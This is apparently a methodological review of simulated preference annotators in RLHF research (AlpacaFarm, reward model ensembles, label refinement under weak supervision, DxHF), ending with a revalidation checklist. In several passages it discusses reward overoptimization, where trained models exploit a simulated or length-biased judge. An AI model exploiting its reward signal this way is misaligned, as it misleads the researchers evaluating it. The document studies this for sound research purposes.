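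The range of requests was also narrow. Dubois and colleagues left out toxic and unsafe requests, as well as questions about the chatbot itself, when they selected 200 real questions to check their test set. Their trained models could write at most 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The validation therefore provides little evidence about refusals, long documents or extended conversations.

AlpacaFarm also assumes that the simulator can use a much more powerful language model than the one being trained. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of state-of-the-art models have no stronger model to use as a judge, and they suggest studying simulators that use the same model for judging and training. GPT-4 can detect many of the mistakes in LLaMA 7B's answers, but a judge no stronger than the model being trained will share more of that model's mistakes, so training could reinforce them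 without lowering the simulated win-rate.

The right amount of noise depends on the raters. Suppose a researcher wants to imitate trained specialists who make their usual choice 85% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators makes its usual choice only about 80% of the time even without random label flips, so adding flips would make it a worse match for the specialists.

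Replacing the pool's models has a similar effect. The pool relies on OpenAI's online service, so it changes whenever OpenAI withdraws or updates a model. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, and the same 25% flip rate would then produce less total variability than it did in 2023.

### Borrowing the 25% flip rate

Coste and colleagues adopted a 25% flip rate for their study of reward model ensembles because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. Dubois and colleagues had chosen that rate for a different reason, its effect on overoptimization.

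A disagreement rate is not the same as a flip rate, however. Suppose two labels for a pair would always match without noise, and each flips independently with probability $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them flips, which has probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

A 25% flip rate therefore makes two labels disagree 37.5% of the time. For 25% disagreement, the flip rate should be about 15%. Coste and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 60% to 75%, which correspond to flip rates of about 28% to 15%. Their 25% rate is within that range but toward the noisy end. It also matches AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers if all pairs are equally hard, because two of those workers would then agree 62.5% of the time.

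The borrowed rate makes little difference to their main conclusion. Both of their cautious ways of combining five reward scores helped whether 0%, 25% or 35% of labels were flipped. But averaging the scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-*n* only when no labels were flipped. A researcher deciding whether averaging is enough therefore needs a good estimate of the noise in real human labels.

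Nobody checked these conclusions with human raters. The ensembles raised the final best-of-*n* score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, but those scores came from AlpacaFarm's reward model. In AlpacaFarm's own experiment, human win-rates appeared to fall when a reward model trained on the same human labels selected the answers, so people may not prefer an answer with a high gold score.

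With noisy labels and a 44-million-parameter reward model, the gold model scored the answers chosen by ensembles higher than those chosen by single reward models on about 58% of prompts. Having people judge 1,000 such pairs would test directly whether humans agree, and would cost $300 at AlpacaFarm's rates. The standard error would be 1.6 points, so a true win rate of 58% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%.

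BSPO, a 2025 method for reducing overoptimization, used AlpacaFarm's data with a new gold reward model. AlpacaFarm's validation does not extend to the new model, because that model defines which answers count as better. It needs its own comparison with human judgments, especially on the heavily optimized answers that such studies examine.

### Weak supervisors and hurried workers

Other researchers have run a simulation and then repeated at least part of it with people. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when tasks become too hard for people to supervise reliably. It cites AlpacaFarm as a precedent for simulating supervision with language models, but its simulated supervisors are weaker than the models being trained.

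In their simulation, a small model learned from correct examples and then wrote imperfect example answers for new questions. A classifier built on the same small model chose between pairs of answers. A larger model learned first from the example answers and then, through DPO, from the classifier's choices. The tasks were grade-school math, database queries, and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

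DPO added little or nothing when both the example answers and the comparisons were unreliable. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in setting the coefficient $\beta$, which controls how close DPO keeps the model to its starting point. The model overoptimized the faulty comparisons when $\beta$ was small, and when $\beta$ was large it stayed too close to a starting model that had learned mistakes from the example answers.

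Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the example answers. A model writes a new answer to a question it has not trained on, and the supervisor compares it with the current example and can replace the example if the new answer is better. A fresh model then trains on the revised set. When a two-billion-parameter model supervised a seven-billion-parameter one on math, accuracy after four rounds was 37.9% with label refinement and 34.1% with DPO.

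Ye and colleagues then collected example answers and comparisons from online workers under time limits:

| | Simulation | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Math, database queries, instructions with some unsafe requests | Alpaca instructions without unsafe requests |
| Size of trained model | 7 or 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Example answers | Written by a small model | 1,000, written in one to two minutes each |
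| Comparisons | Made by a small classifier | 1,000 per method and round, made in 30 to 60 seconds each |
| DPO | Little or no gain, sometimes a loss | Slow gains, or quick gains that leveled off |
| Label refinement | Better than DPO | Better than DPO |
| Judge of finished models | Correct answers for math and queries, GPT-4o for instructions | GPT-4o |

The human study had two rounds for each method, so it needed 4,000 comparisons in all. Each worker wrote 15 answers or compared 50 pairs, which implies about 67 writers and 20 judges for each set of 1,000 comparisons. Screening questions removed inattentive workers. On more than 20% of questions in both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human-written one.

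Label refinement worked better than DPO in both the simulation and the human study. With only two methods, the rankings would match by chance half the time, but the human study also showed DPO leveling off when $\beta$ was small. But the human results most resembled a different simulated condition, in which the example answers were unreliable and the comparisons were always correct. The small classifier therefore made human comparisons look less reliable than they were on this task.

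Ye and colleagues suggest that comparing answers to Alpaca instructions is fairly easy even under time pressure. Using only the 30% of comparisons in which workers were most confident may also have helped DPO. They chose that share because it had worked best in the first round. The simulation also kept only the classifier's most confident choices, but a weak model can be confidently wrong in ways that people are not. The two studies also used different tasks, so their different results for DPO cannot be attributed to the supervisors alone.

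People supplied the training data in this study, but GPT-4o judged the finished models. The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, and label refinement replaced some of the workers' answers with model-written ones. If this made the trained model's answers longer, a judge that favors length could have overstated the method's lead. Having people compare the two final models' answers to 805 instructions would test whether the lead was overstated, and would cost $242 at AlpacaFarm's rates.

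Ye and colleagues also tried two versions of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels. After four rounds on the same math task, these versions reached 35.3% and 33.9%, close to ordinary DPO's 34.1%. The researchers suspect that they helped so little because the small model's errors were systematic. A simulator that flipped labels uniformly at random could have made both versions look more useful than they are when supervisors make consistent mistakes.

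### A simulated interface test repeated with people

*DxHF* tests an interface for collecting labels that breaks two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the answers. The simulation used 50 pairs from HH-RLHF and treated the original human choices as the correct labels. A language model scored either the whole answers or their separate claims, and simulated annotators chose between the answers according to the Boltzmann model, at rationality levels from 0 to 10.

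The most accurate strategy at every level of rationality split answers into claims, ranked the claims by relevance and linked similar ones. When rationality was below 2, every version that used separate claims was more accurate than reading the whole text. The paper takes this as evidence that decomposition helps most when annotators are unsure.

In the human study, 160 people each judged five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one:

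| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original labels | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Gain among the 138 people who were less than fully certain | | 6.4 points |
| Average extra time per judgment | | 18 seconds |

As in the simulation, people did better with the interface, and less certain people gained more. Both differences are statistically significant. But the study used only ten pairs of answers, and the test treats each person as one observation. The study therefore gives good evidence that the interface would help other people on these ten pairs, but much weaker evidence that it would help on new pairs.

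The way the simulation combined scores may also partly explain its result. Its formulas add the scores of an answer's claims, although the text describes the simplest version as an average. Adding scores instead of averaging them widens the gap between answers, which has the same effect as raising the annotator's rationality. Suppose two complete answers score 0.8 and 0.6. At a rationality of 2, the annotator prefers the better one 60% of the time. If each answer has eight claims with the same average scores, the totals are 6.4 and 4.8, and the annotator prefers the better one 96% of the time.

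Separate claims would therefore look especially helpful at low rationality even if they contained no extra information. The gain among uncertain people could still be real, but it may match the simulation only by coincidence. Repeating the simulation with average scores would test this without new human labels.

A follow-up study with 36 people removed one feature of the interface at a time. Agreement with the original labels was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without links and about 63% without ranking. The simulation had also placed the full version ahead of the one without links. But each human figure comes from 108 judgments and has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the differences are too small to confirm the order.

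The simulation could not predict the extra 18 seconds because it does not model how people read. According to the paper, the simulation treats all comparisons of claims equally, while people attend to some and skip others. A researcher deciding whether the interface is worth using would need the human study to measure both time and accuracy.

A better interface also changes the rater behavior that a simulator has to imitate. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each original label came from one person as reliable as the participants were with the ordinary interface. The agreement rates then imply that participants went against the usual preference about 26% of the time with the ordinary interface and 16% with the new one. A simulator tuned to the ordinary interface would be too noisy for the new one, even with the same workers and answers.

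### Evidence from simulated users

Unlike simulated annotators, simulated users hold a conversation with an AI agent in place of a person, for example to ask for help with a task, and may rate the agent afterward. A 2026 comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks found that the simulators were more cooperative than the people and often gave more generous ratings. Other 2026 work found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the user.

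Excess cooperation has no direct equivalent in AlpacaFarm's task. A cooperative user makes the agent's job easier by giving clear information at the right time, but a pairwise annotator can't help the model this way because it sees the answers only after the model has written them. If a researcher extended AlpacaFarm to longer conversations and used simulated users to produce them, excess cooperation would make those conversations unusually easy, and the annotators would be comparing answers from them.

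Generous ratings matter less in pairwise labeling, because adding one point to both answers' scores doesn't change which one is preferred. They would still cause errors if the simulator were more generous to one kind of answer, such as answers that are confident but incomplete.

The nine-point variation is a warning for users of any simulator. In AlpacaFarm's simulated results, PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points, so the order could reverse if changing the simulating model shifted one method's win-rate by much more than the other's. Scoring the same finished models with a second pool would show whether this happens, and would cost about $10 per model if that pool were as cheap as AlpacaFarm's.

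### When and how to revalidate

Different changes call for different first checks:

| Change | Likely problem | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New raters, instructions to raters or interface | Wrong amount of disagreement, or different tastes | Collect repeated human labels on the same pairs |
| New annotator model or prompt | New systematic errors | Relabel pairs that already have human labels |
| New model to train | Closer answers, or errors that the judge shares | Collect human labels on the new model's answers |
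| New kind of task | Any of the above | Collect human labels on the new task before training |
| New training method | Answers that exploit the simulated judge | Have people judge a model trained in simulation |
| Stronger optimization | A decline that the simulator misses | Have people judge an early and a late version |

Revalidating a simulator takes the least work when only the annotator model changes, because the old human labels still show what the raters prefer. However, newer language models may have seen AlpacaFarm's public labels in training, which could inflate their measured agreement with people. Testing them on a small set of unpublished labels avoids this problem.

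Whatever the change, a researcher can start with the cheapest checks and stop as soon as one fails clearly:

1. Collect two human labels and two simulated labels on each of 500 new pairs. At AlpacaFarm's rates this costs about $312. Compare how often people agree with one another, how often simulated labels do, and how often the two sources agree. If simulated labels agree with one another too often, adding noise may help. If they agree with people only about half the time, the simulator should not label training data for this task.
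2. Examine the disagreements by length, format and the type of mistake in each answer. If the simulator consistently favors a feature that one of the candidate methods produces more often, correct this before comparing the methods. Random flips will not remove it.
3. Have people compare finished models directly with one another, including at least one trained on simulated labels. Each comparison on 805 instructions costs $242. If the simulator and people clearly prefer different models, stop using the simulator to rank them.
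4. For new tasks or large changes to the model, train the two leading methods on human labels as well, and have people compare the results. If the order clearly reverses, the simulator is unsuitable for choosing between them.
5. If the simulator will also guide settings, have people compare an early and a heavily optimized version of the same model. If they clearly prefer the early version while the simulated win-rate keeps rising, do not use the simulator to decide when training should end.

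The first step has no strict pass mark because AlpacaFarm would fail many reasonable ones, even though it ranked the four preference methods correctly. Formal tests for replacing human raters can't be used to set one either, because they measure only labels. Low agreement is therefore a reason to run the later checks before relying on the simulator.

"Clearly" needs to be defined before anyone sees the results. One reasonable rule is that the simulated and human preferences must both differ from an even split by more than two standard errors, or about 3.5 percentage points with 805 comparisons. If only one does, the result is inconclusive and more human judgments are needed. For example, AlpacaFarm's simulated and human preferences disagreed over ChatGPT and PPO, but only the simulated preference was clear.

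Step 4 costs about $3,300 in labels and judgments for two methods, and nearly all of that pays for the 10,000 human training labels. Running the experiment with people costs about the same, so step 4 makes sense only when several later experiments will use the same simulator.
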